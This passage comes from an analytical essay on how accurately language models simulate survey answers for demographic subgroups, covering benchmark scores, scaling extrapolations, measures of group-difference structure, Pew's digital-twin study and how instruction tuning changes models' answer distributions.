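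The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which means it had about 40% less error than a uniform guess. Ten models scored below zero, which means they had more error than a uniform guess.

In each model family that Hu and colleagues tested at several sizes, larger models generally scored higher. The relationship was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of points. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, they wrote that further scaling might well produce highly accurate simulators. In the 2026 version, they removed that sentence and wrote that the trend implies diminishing returns.

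The scores support the more cautious reading. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the score rose from −12.04 at 3 billion parameters to 23.76 at 32 billion and 27.61 at 72 billion. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters was about 35 points between the first two sizes and 11 between the last two. The Qwen2.5 base models gained only about 1 point between 32 and 72 billion parameters. There are few data points, but the gains seem to slow before the score reaches 50 out of 100.

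Scores also fell when the prompt named a specific group instead of the general population. Averaged over five of the best models, the changes included:

| Attribute in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural | −3.17 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
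| Gender | −1.24 |

Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so they regard these drops as an upper limit. The largest drop is for one of the attributes that define the Bangladeshi women.

The argument about scale depends on whether the drop shrinks as models grow, and a comparison of five strong models can't settle that. Within this small set, greater overall accuracy did not go with a smaller drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 3.13 points, while DeepSeek-V3, which scores about 8 points lower overall, lost 1.27.

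General ability predicts SimBench scores much better than it predicts error in the individual regions that Ziems and colleagues studied. SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 (r² = 0.88) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but this was across only eight models. SimBench also averages over 20 datasets, so its score can rise smoothly with general ability even if error for some populations in those datasets does not fall smoothly.

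Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and newer models can do much better than a score of 40 suggests, at least for populations that pollsters survey often. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 with a few example answers in the prompt. On European opinion surveys, their total variation distances were 0.0616 and 0.0607, so both put about 6% of the probability on the wrong options. On new questions, the distance fell from 0.0369 for Opus 5 to 0.0331 for Opus 5.5.

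The same work compares Opus 5 and 5.5 with its own much smaller system, which runs on a single 32 GB graphics card. The small system matched the larger models on the survey families it was trained on, with a distance of 0.0608. On the new questions, its distance of 0.0468 was clearly worse than theirs. Relevant survey data could apparently make up for a lack of scale on familiar surveys, but not on new questions. Opus 5 and 5.5 may differ from the small system, and from each other, in training text as well as size.

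Not every recent comparison favours stronger models. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested models on 15 social science studies and found larger errors in the response distributions of three frontier models than in those of an open model with 35 billion parameters. Training after the base-model stage may be responsible, and scaling curves for base models can't predict its effects.

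### Eighty-three times the compute

Ziems and colleagues estimate that the KL divergence for Myanmar will approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They start from 0.48, the lowest divergence that any of the 35 open models reached, and assume that each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by 0.25. Reaching zero would therefore take 0.48/0.25 = 1.92 tenfold increases, and 10^1.92 is about 83.

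This calculation extends a straight line, which can't continue indefinitely. Another tenfold increase would bring the KL divergence to −0.25, but KL divergence can't be negative. The curve has to flatten somewhere, and the forecast depends on it staying straight until the error is almost gone.

The calculation also doesn't match the formula that Ziems and colleagues give for their fits, which relates the logarithm of the error to the logarithm of compute. If −0.25 is the β in that formula, each tenfold increase multiplies the error by 10^−0.25, or 0.56, and does not subtract a fixed amount. With 83 times the compute, the error falls to

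0.48 × 83^−0.25 = 0.16.

A model with this error would still predict a split of about 76 to 24 for the group that splits evenly between two options. Lowering the error to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute.

A KL divergence near 0.05 may be the best any model can achieve on some of these groups. When 30 people answer a question with four options, random variation in who answered creates an average KL divergence of about 3/(2 × 30) = 0.05 between the survey's shares and the group's true shares. Even a model that returned the true shares would have that much measured error on average.

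Another weakness is that the slope comes from the small models trained on DCLM, while the starting value of 0.48 comes from one of the 35 open models. One of these, Yi-1.5 34B, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about 7,000 times as much as the largest run in the DCLM suite. The suite doesn't show whether the slope is the same at that scale.

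A rough check suggests that it isn't. If the best model for Myanmar used as much compute as Yi-1.5 34B, and the straight line had held from the suite's largest run, that run would have had an error of about 1.45. On a question with four options, a uniform guess can't have a KL divergence above ln 4, or 1.39. The power law would imply an error of 4.4, which is even less plausible. Either progress on Myanmar slowed somewhere in between, or the open models' training was less useful for this purpose than the suite's. But the check depends on which model was best. If it used 2 × 10²² FLOPs, the straight line would imply an error of 1.06 for the suite's largest run, which is quite possible.

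A similar problem affects their forecasting task, where the best open model predicted 65% of answers correctly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that a gain of 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the compute, and that accuracy would never exceed about 77%. That ceiling matches the point where a straight line relating accuracy to error reaches zero error. But a model with zero error on this task would give every correct answer a probability of 1, so its accuracy would be 100%. The line must therefore bend before zero error, and 77% is not a real limit.

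Ziems and colleagues advise caution about such extrapolations but cite a test that supports them. William Held, one of the team, extended a fit to 300 times the compute of its largest run and predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%. Even so, if the corpus doesn't identify a subgroup's answers, a model's loss can fall exactly as predicted while its error on the subgroup levels off.

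### Curves with and without a floor

Better data on the same range of models would do little to settle whether the error has a floor. The three invented curves below all start at an error of 1. The straight line falls by about 0.18 with each tenfold increase in compute. The power law is C^−0.10, where C is compute relative to the smallest model, and it approaches zero. The last curve, 0.4 + 0.6 · C^−0.207, never falls below 0.4.

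| Compute, C | Straight line | Power law | Curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

From C = 1 to C = 100, the range that the DCLM suite covers, the power law and the curve with a floor are never more than about 0.02 apart. If the points followed a trend like this with an r² of 0.85, they would scatter around it by about 0.05, so seven such points would not be enough to tell the two curves apart. At a million times the starting compute, the power law gives an error of 0.25 and the curve with a floor gives 0.43. Nearly all of that 0.43 is the floor, which no amount of compute would remove.

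A high r² doesn't distinguish the three curves either, because all of them would fit the same points well. A high r² shows that error fell steadily over the range the researchers tested. The conclusion that error will keep falling to zero comes from the choice of formula, because a formula without a constant term has no floor above zero, whatever the data.

Developers could narrow the possibilities by training larger models on the same corpus. At C = 10,000, the power law and the curve with a floor differ by 0.09, which careful measurement could detect. For the DCLM suite, C = 10,000 corresponds to a run of 10²² FLOPs, well below what Yi-1.5 34B used.

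If error stopped falling as models grew, that floor could have several explanations. Noise from small survey samples produces a floor, a poor method of eliciting the model's answers can also produce one, and weak identification can look like one. Researchers can reduce the noise by interviewing more people, and they can test other elicitation methods. If error on Myanmar then stayed level as models were trained on more English web pages, but fell once they were trained on interviews in Burmese, missing information would be the most likely cause.

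## Matching the average and matching the differences between groups

A scaling curve for subgroups usually plots a model's average error over many groups. This average can fall even if the model learns nothing about how the groups differ.

Suppose groups A, B and C are equally large, and 50%, 60% and 70% of their members favour a policy. A small model estimates 40% for every group, a medium-sized model 50%, and a large model 60%. Their average errors are 20, 10 and 6.7 percentage points. A graph of these errors would look like steady progress on subgroups, although none of the models distinguishes A from C.

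The large model has reached the population-average baseline, since 60% is the overall share. Its error can't fall further until it learns something about the groups. If it never does, its error levels off at 6.7 points, all of which comes from missing group differences.

A formula splits the two kinds of error. For one answer option and n equally weighted groups, let pᵢ be group i's share in the survey, qᵢ its share in the model, and p̄ and q̄ the averages over groups. Then

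(1/n) Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² = (q̄ − p̄)² + (1/n) Σ [(qᵢ − q̄) − (pᵢ − p̄)]².

The first term on the right is the error in the average, and the second is the error in the differences between groups. In squared percentage points, the small model's total of 467 splits into 400 and 67, and the large model's total of 67 splits into 0 and 67, so all of the improvement was in the average.

The second term also shows how much a model must know about groups before using that knowledge pays off. Let S be the standard deviation of the groups' shares in the survey, M the standard deviation in the model, and r the correlation between the two sets of shares. The second term equals S² + M² − 2rSM, and for the baseline it is S². A model therefore beats the baseline on group differences only if

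r > M / (2S).

If a model's predictions vary across groups as much as the survey results do, their correlation with those results must exceed 0.5 to produce less error than predicting the overall average for every group. If the predictions vary only 30% as much, the correlation needs to exceed only 0.15. Error is smallest when M = rS, where M is the model's spread across groups, S is the survey's spread and r is the correlation, so a model with weak information about groups should understate their differences. A model that flattens group differences may therefore still have information about them.

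### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) compared models with World Values Survey respondents from five countries and three survey waves between 1995 and 2018. They grouped the respondents by sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and merged rare profiles until every group had at least 20 members, which left 687 groups. The questions covered happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people.

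Boelaert and colleagues found that each model had a strong bias on each topic and varied its answers little, and that the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. They call this machine bias. It differs from what critics had suspected, which was that models favour certain social groups. On happiness, the groups simulated by Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, differed less than the groups in the survey. The median earth mover's distance between two groups' answers was 0.033 for the model and 0.115 for the survey.

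A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will produce this pattern. If it puts every group near 60%, it seems to represent group B very well and groups A and C badly. On another question, its standard answer may happen to be close to group A's. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question, a group's distance from the model's average answer contributed more to the model's error for that group than the group's demographic traits did.

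The format of the question can produce a similar illusion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tests 43 models on a US census survey. When the researchers randomised the order of the answer options, models of every size moved towards choosing each option equally often. A group whose members are evenly divided will then look well represented.

The real group differences were at least partly predictable. Boelaert and colleagues also fitted a simple linear model to survey data from the other groups to predict a group's answers from its demographic traits. Most of the language models' predictions were worse than the linear model's and only slightly better than a random shuffle of the survey responses.

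### Accuracy, variation and structure

da Silva and colleagues reproduced this study and added a way to tell apart models with the same average error. They score a model on three measures, each from 0 to 1:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average earth mover's distance between the model's and the survey's answers for each group.
- Adaptability compares the amount of variation between groups. It takes the median distance between pairs of groups in the model, divides it by the median in the survey, and inverts the ratio if it exceeds 1.
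- Structure is the rank correlation between the model's and the survey's lists of distances between pairs of groups, with negative values set to zero.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three measures, so it is zero if any measure is zero. The table applies the measures to five invented models of groups A, B and C. It is adapted from an example by da Silva and colleagues, who used bell curves instead of percentages.

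| | A | B | C | Average error | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 50% | 60% | 70% | | | | | |
| Baseline | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6.7 points | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 40% | 60% | 80% | 6.7 points | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Swapped | 60% | 50% | 70% | 6.7 points | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Too low | 35% | 45% | 55% | 15 points | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
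| Reversed | 70% | 60% | 50% | 13.3 points | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The baseline, the exaggerated model and the swapped model have the same average error and the same average answer, and differ only on the other two measures. The "too low" model has more than twice the baseline's error, but it gets every difference between groups right.

The reversed model swaps the most and least favourable groups but still gets a perfect structure score, because the score uses distances, which have no direction. Mixture models have a similar problem, since the data determine the clusters but not which cluster is which. When a model has a high structure score, researchers also need to check that the differences run in the right direction.

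da Silva and colleagues applied the measures to six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, to versions of these with further training, to Mixtral and to GPT-5.6 Terra. Counting each combination of model version, question and elicitation method separately gives 164 runs. The median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three measures in 159 runs.

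The model's accuracy of 0.83 was lower than that of the population-average baseline, which scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. The baseline matched or beat the model in 157 of the 164 runs. In 52 runs, the model's average error was more than twice the baseline's.

Greater variation between groups did not improve the structure correlation much. Of the 52 runs with models as released (excluding Mixtral), 43 understated the variation between groups and nine overstated it. Only one of those nine had a correlation above 0.1.

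However, a model can have group information and still lose to the baseline, because the baseline uses the survey's true average, which the model has to estimate. Terra's answers on religious attendance are a real example of the "too low" problem in the table, or close to it. Terra was less accurate than the baseline, but its overall score was 0.73. Since no model's accuracy exceeded 0.833 on that question with sampled answers, Terra's structure score must have been at least 0.46.

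Noise in the survey also lowers structure scores. The groups average about 39 members. If a population split 25%, 55%, 17% and 3% over the four happiness options, two random samples of 39 people from it would lie about 0.06 apart, about half the survey's median distance of 0.115. Part of the survey's pattern of distances is therefore due to chance, and even a model that returned every group's true shares would score below 1. The same noise exaggerates Mixtral's flattening, because the model's token probabilities contain no sampling noise. But noise alone can't explain a median structure score of 0.06 when Terra reached 0.46 or more on one of the same questions.

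### Fine-tuning on national averages

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. da Silva and colleagues tested CultureLLM, which fine-tunes a model on 50 World Values Survey questions and about a thousand or more paraphrases of them. Each question or paraphrase has a single target answer, derived from one country's overall responses. The researchers made a German and a Mexican version of each of the six open models, and kept the four test questions out of the training data.

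The Mexican training moved the models' average answer in Mexico closer to the survey's by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. It left structure almost unchanged (a mean change of −0.004) but reduced the differences between Mexican groups, and median adaptability fell from 0.62 to 0.42. The German training moved the average answer further from the survey's by 0.084, and median adaptability fell from 0.75 to 0.50.

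This training data could not have identified the group differences, because it contains only one answer per question for the whole country. Training on it also rewards a model for giving every Mexican the same answer.

The one test of training on subgroup data had a disappointing result. da Silva and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on SubPOP, a collection of 71,026 response distributions for 22 American subgroups, and median structure fell from 0.055 to 0.032. Training the same model on the response distributions of whole countries instead raised it to 0.082. However, SubPOP covers only Americans, while the test compares groups across five countries, and two of the four test questions have no counterpart in SubPOP. The result suggests that training on subgroup data from one population may not transfer to another, but it is weak evidence about what such data can do for the groups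 it covers.

### Model size and group structure

da Silva and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect of size, but they list overall scores by model and question. Two model families appear at two sizes each, and GPT-5.6 Terra can be set beside an older OpenAI model from the GPT-3 line. The scores below come from sampled answers of models as released.

| | Happiness | Political ideology | Religious attendance | Social trust |
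|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4, smaller | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The larger Gemma did better than the smaller one on three questions and much worse on happiness. The larger Qwen did better only on trust. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen had the highest happiness score of any model in the study. These results show no clear trend with size, but with only two pairs and four questions, a modest trend could easily be missed.

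Terra's lead over GPT-3 unexpectedly comes from telling which groups differ, not from matching the average answer. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the two models within each age band, country, education level and so on, for a total of 120 comparisons. Terra had better structure in 109, but a closer average in only 54 and a better amount of variation in only 25. The models differ in age, training text and later training, so the gain can't be credited to scale. It does show that training on text doesn't always limit a model to the near-zero structure scores found in most runs.

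### Simulated twins of survey panellists

Models might do better with more information than age, sex and education. For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew Research Center built a "digital twin" for each of several thousand members of its American Trends Panel, a standing sample of US adults. The prompt gave the model the person's demographic traits, party, past votes and 71 answers to an earlier survey, along with notes containing further conclusions GPT-5.1 had drawn about them. The twin then answered a new survey, one question at a time.

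Pew Research Center used Claude Opus 4.6 to repeat three surveys from January, March and April 2026. The simulated twins' results differed from the human panel's by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the error was larger for most groups.

| Group | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| High-school education or less | 13.6 |
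| Democrats and leaners | 13.6 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Republicans and leaners | 16.1 |

Both parties have larger errors than the public as a whole because errors in opposite directions cancel when the groups are combined. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found even more cancellation. Their simulated respondents were off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the model pulled every group towards an even split. They published the study with Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in the answer.

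The twins at Pew Research Center often made the opposite error and exaggerated group differences. Among real Democrats, 45% said it is bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more, compared with 14% of Republicans. Among the twins, the figures were 86% and 9%, which widened the gap from 31 points to 77. Among real Hispanic adults, 42% said they were likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 25% of other adults. Among the twins, the figures were 97% and 22%.

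Some of this exaggeration could arise even if the model had accurate information. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour a policy, and each twin gives the likelier answer for its party. All of the Democratic twins and none of the Republican twins would then favour it. One of Pew Research Center's results fits this explanation closely. The most common answer among Americans, given by 42%, was that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, and 98% of the twins chose that answer.

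A tendency to always give the likelier answer doesn't explain the World Cup result. More Hispanic adults said they were unlikely to follow the tournament (48%) than likely, so an accurate model with that tendency would have erred towards "unlikely". A stereotype is a better explanation. It may come from the model's training, or the notes about each person may have strengthened it, since they are inferences from the person's profile.

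Pew Research Center also ran the January survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus 4.6. The two models' estimates differed most for Republicans. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, but the estimate was 46% from Opus and 88% from GPT. Among Republicans, 74% approved of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. The Opus estimate was 85%, while in GPT's simulated answers 63% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. GPT and Opus came closest to the public's answers on almost entirely different questions.

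OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By December 2026, both companies had released several newer models. Pew Research Center expects that newer models could have smaller errors, so the 12-point figure describes those two models and this method. The finding that two models with similar average errors can produce opposite descriptions of the same group may last longer.

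### Group differences in other surveys

The broadest recent test, Ratto's *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (2026), compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology and values. The models predicted specific groups' answers less accurately than the survey's overall average would have. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They flattened group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and their answers rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. These results agree with the drop in SimBench scores when a prompt names a group. Ratto also co-authored *Population Fidelity* with da Silva, so the two papers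 are not fully independent.

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models a real person's earlier answers together with a randomly chosen person's demographic record. They then sorted the simulated answers in two ways, by the person's real group and by the group named in the prompt. The models' group differences came mainly from the label in the prompt. These differences therefore reflect what the model associates with the label, and the model applies them even to people whose own answers don't fit them. Relying on the label is not a fault in itself when the aim is to estimate a group's answers, since the model is then given only a label.

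Those associations were more accurate for circumstances than for attitudes. Wang, Shan and Ku found that models preserved group differences in savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The larger models they tested, with up to 72 billion parameters, did the same. One explanation is that text is a more reliable record of who has savings than of who distrusts the government. Another is that developers train models to avoid generalising about what groups believe. But Ratto found that models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, which complicates both explanations because these are circumstances too.

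*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports more favourable evidence from a study with a preregistered analysis, which compared simulated answers with those residents later gave. For three of the four group divisions tested, the simulations predicted which of 21 questions the groups would answer differently, and in which direction. Individual predictions could still be wrong. For example, simulated Black respondents reported keeping their windows open for less time than simulated White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, while the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. The model can't have memorised the results because the survey had not yet been carried out, so its successes must come from more general information about these groups.

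### What would explain these errors

Models trained on similar text may give different answers for the same group because the text doesn't determine the answer. They may also differ because they estimate a well-determined quantity poorly, or because they have learned the same thing and express it differently. Disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The comparison of Opus and GPT shows signs of this last problem. Pew Research Center found that, on all kinds of subjects, GPT favoured the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" or "not at all", while Opus favoured middle options such as "somewhat". A pattern that appears regardless of the question is more likely to come from how a model answers than from what its training text contains about Republicans. Neither developer publishes its training corpus, so outsiders can't tell how similar the two models' training text was.

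Asking one model in several ways would help isolate elicitation error. In the tests by da Silva and colleagues, token probabilities and sampled answers ranked the models in similar order, but both methods had the model answer as a single interviewee. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, found that asking for a whole distribution was consistently more accurate than questioning simulated individuals, and that the errors varied more predictably across demographic groups. Pew Research Center accepts that such estimates are usually more accurate, but wanted individual answers so that it could break the results down by any group. The important test here is whether stated percentages also get the differences between groups right. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) argues for checking both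 the group means and the gap between them. If the right pattern appeared in the percentages but not in the sampled answers, the model must have learned it. Researchers can also look for that pattern in a model's internal workings.

Separating estimation error from identification failure requires models trained on the same known corpus. If the corpus identifies the group differences, larger models should increasingly agree with each other and with the human survey data. If it doesn't, they may keep disagreeing or agree on a wrong answer, so the test needs the survey data as well as comparisons between models.

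The 85 models that Held and colleagues trained on DCLM would suit a first version of this test. Researchers could split each model's error into the error in the average and the error in the differences between groups, and plot each against compute. If the error in the differences fell steadily, some of it must have been estimation error. If it stayed flat while the error in the average fell, the gains from scale over that range would come mostly from matching the average better. Even then, the models might have been too small for the error in the differences to start falling.

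Comparing published and unpublished group differences can help show whether a model lacks information about a difference or has the information but fails to express it. Pollsters often publish differences by party or age, while other differences of the same size have never been published. With the same prompts and equally large survey samples, both kinds should be about equally hard for a model to express. If larger models closed the gap with the survey only on the published differences, missing information would be the likelier explanation for the gap that remained on the unpublished ones.

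## Why larger or instruction-tuned models sometimes do worse

A base model and its instruction-tuned version share a pre-training corpus, so if the tuned version simulates a group less accurately, gaps in that corpus can't explain the decline. Comparing the two versions is one of the few ways to observe elicitation error separately from missing information.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared language models with survey respondents in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their data set, OpinionQA, covers 60 US demographic groups and topics from abortion to automation. They read each model's answers from its token probabilities, first with no respondent described and then with a group named in the prompt, and found substantial misalignment with people's views. Base models came closer to the human distributions than tuned ones. But Meister and colleagues found with GPT-4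 that token probabilities are a poor way to measure a tuned model's answers, so these early results can't show how much of the difference came from tuning and how much from the method.

### Thirteen pairs of models

Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in SimBench by asking tuned models for percentages, while still reading token probabilities from base models. Their results include 13 base models that each have a tuned counterpart of the same size. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than a uniform guess.

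| Model and parameters | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
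| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |

The tuned version did worse in all five pairs below 10 billion parameters and better in seven of the eight above. Small models may be bad at stating percentages that add up to 100. If so, part of the steep rise in tuned models' scores with size reflects greater skill at stating percentages rather than greater knowledge of people.

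Base models' scores rise less with size, and sometimes fall. The 70-billion-parameter base Llama scored about 3 points lower than the 8-billion one. But to save memory, Hu and colleagues stored each parameter of the 70-billion models in 4 bits, while they used 8 bits for smaller base models. In a check on the tuned 8-billion Llama, going from 16-bit to 4-bit storage raised the total variation distance from 0.262 to 0.272, which lowers the score by about 3 points. Compression could therefore explain all of the larger base model's lower score.

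The effect of tuning also depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues measure disagreement by normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K,

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i and K is the number of options. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people split evenly over all the options. The invented shares for the Bangladeshi women (80%, 10%, 5% and 5%) have an entropy of 0.51. On a yes-or-no question, a split of about 76 to 24 has an entropy of 0.8.

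Hu and colleagues sorted the questions into 25 bins by entropy and calculated how much tuning changed the score in each. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero near an entropy of 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. Across the bins, the correlation between entropy and the change in score was −0.942.

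Entropy is a good guide to the average effect of tuning but not to the error on any one question, because a correlation between averages hides most of the variation between questions. In a separate regression on about 208,000 question-model pairs, entropy, the model and the source of the question together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

The base models may also do better on divided questions simply because their answers are close to uniform. A uniform guess is off by 45 percentage points when people split 95 to 5, but by only 5 points when they split 55 to 45. Any model that stays close to even answers will therefore look better as disagreement grows, even if it has learned nothing about the question. The base models in the table score at most 15.90, so their average error is not far below that of a uniform guess. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*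 (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) describes the same illusion, in which evenly divided groups looked well represented.

### Why preferred answers crowd out the others

Hu and colleagues explain the effect of tuning by the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises. Let p be the distribution a model is meant to match and q the model's own. Pre-training minimises KL(p‖q), which is very large if q gives little probability to something common in p. Preference training minimises KL(q‖p), with a different target distribution as p. This mainly penalises the model for producing things that are rare in the target, and much less for leaving out things that are common.

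Suppose the target is a population with two opposed camps and almost nobody in between, and compare two imperfect models of it.

| | Favour | Neutral | Oppose | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 2% | 49% | | |
| Spread-out model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| One-sided model | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The spread-out model does much better on the first measure, because the one-sided model almost never gives the answers that half the population holds. But the one-sided model does better on the second measure, because it rarely gives the neutral answer, which hardly anyone holds. Training that minimises the second measure therefore tends to produce a one-sided model.

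This account is incomplete, because the direction matters only if the model can't match the target. Both divergences are zero when q equals p, and a large model can put any probabilities it likes on four answer letters. The more important change is in the target itself. In the standard form of preference training, the developer rewards replies that people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is

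q(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where p(x) is now the base model's probability for reply x, r(x) is its reward, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a base model answers "favour" 60% of the time and "oppose" 40%, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that raters prefer "favour" in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1 in the usual model of such choices. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises them to 11 to 1, and the model now answers "favour" 92% of the time. If β is 0.2, it answers "favour" 99.6% of the time, so "oppose" almost disappears even though raters preferred it in 27% of comparisons.

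Under the formula, training can also flatten differences between groups or exaggerate them into caricatures, depending on what raters reward. Suppose the base model gives 60% for group A and 40% for group B. If training multiplies the odds of "favour" by 7.4 for both, the figures become 92% and 83%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 9. But if raters reward replies for sounding typical of the group in the prompt, training might multiply the odds by 7.4 for A and divide them by 7.4 for B. The figures then become 92% and 8%, and the gap grows to 83 points (calculated before rounding).

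In both cases, a researcher who knows that training multiplied the odds by 7.4 can divide by 7.4 to recover the original 60% and 40%. The information is still in the model, so the error is purely one of elicitation. In practice nobody knows the multiplier, which probably varies by question and group, so a researcher would need survey data to estimate it.

Hu and colleagues tested OLMo 2 after training on example responses, after training on preferences, and in its final form, and the scores further complicate the explanation.

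| OLMo 2 | Base | After example responses | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

Scores rose during preference training at two of the three model sizes, by 30 points for the 13-billion model, which suggests that preference training is not the main cause of the decline. The consistent fall came at the earlier stage, when the models were trained on example responses. That stage uses the same direction of KL divergence as pre-training, but its target is a narrow set of assistant-like replies. Some of the fall may come from the measurement method, which changed from token probabilities to stated percentages at the same point. The scores are also averages over all questions, so preference training may still have made results worse on questions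 where opinion is divided.

### Gains and losses from tuning

Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate the good and bad effects of tuning. The analysis splits the total effect on score into an indirect part, which passes through the entropy of the model's answers, and a direct part, which doesn't. Tuning lowered entropy by 0.11 on average, and each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.60 points higher. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. The direct effect was +6.46 points, for a total of +4.72.

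Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect to better instruction-following and better reasoning about the person described. But only the tuned models stated percentages, so the +6.46 also includes the effect of changing the method. That effect could be large, because tuned models did much worse when Hu and colleagues read their token probabilities, often scoring far below zero. The indirect effect is uncertain too. If a model handles a question badly, its answers may be both overconfident and wrong, and restoring the lost entropy then wouldn't restore the lost accuracy.

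Training on human behaviour instead of preferred replies may avoid the harmful part of tuning. Centaur and the smaller Minitaur are Llama 3.1 models that Binz and colleagues trained further on the choices people made in the Psych-101 experiments. At 70 billion parameters, the base model scored 1.21, Centaur 8.54 and the instruction-tuned model 16.56. At 8 billion, the base model scored 4.12, Minitaur 14.50 and the instruction-tuned model −0.15. Both behaviour-trained models did better as people disagreed more, while the instruction-tuned models did best when people largely agreed. These gains may not come only from lower elicitation error, because Psych-101 also gave the models new data about people.

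### Playing a respondent and stating percentages

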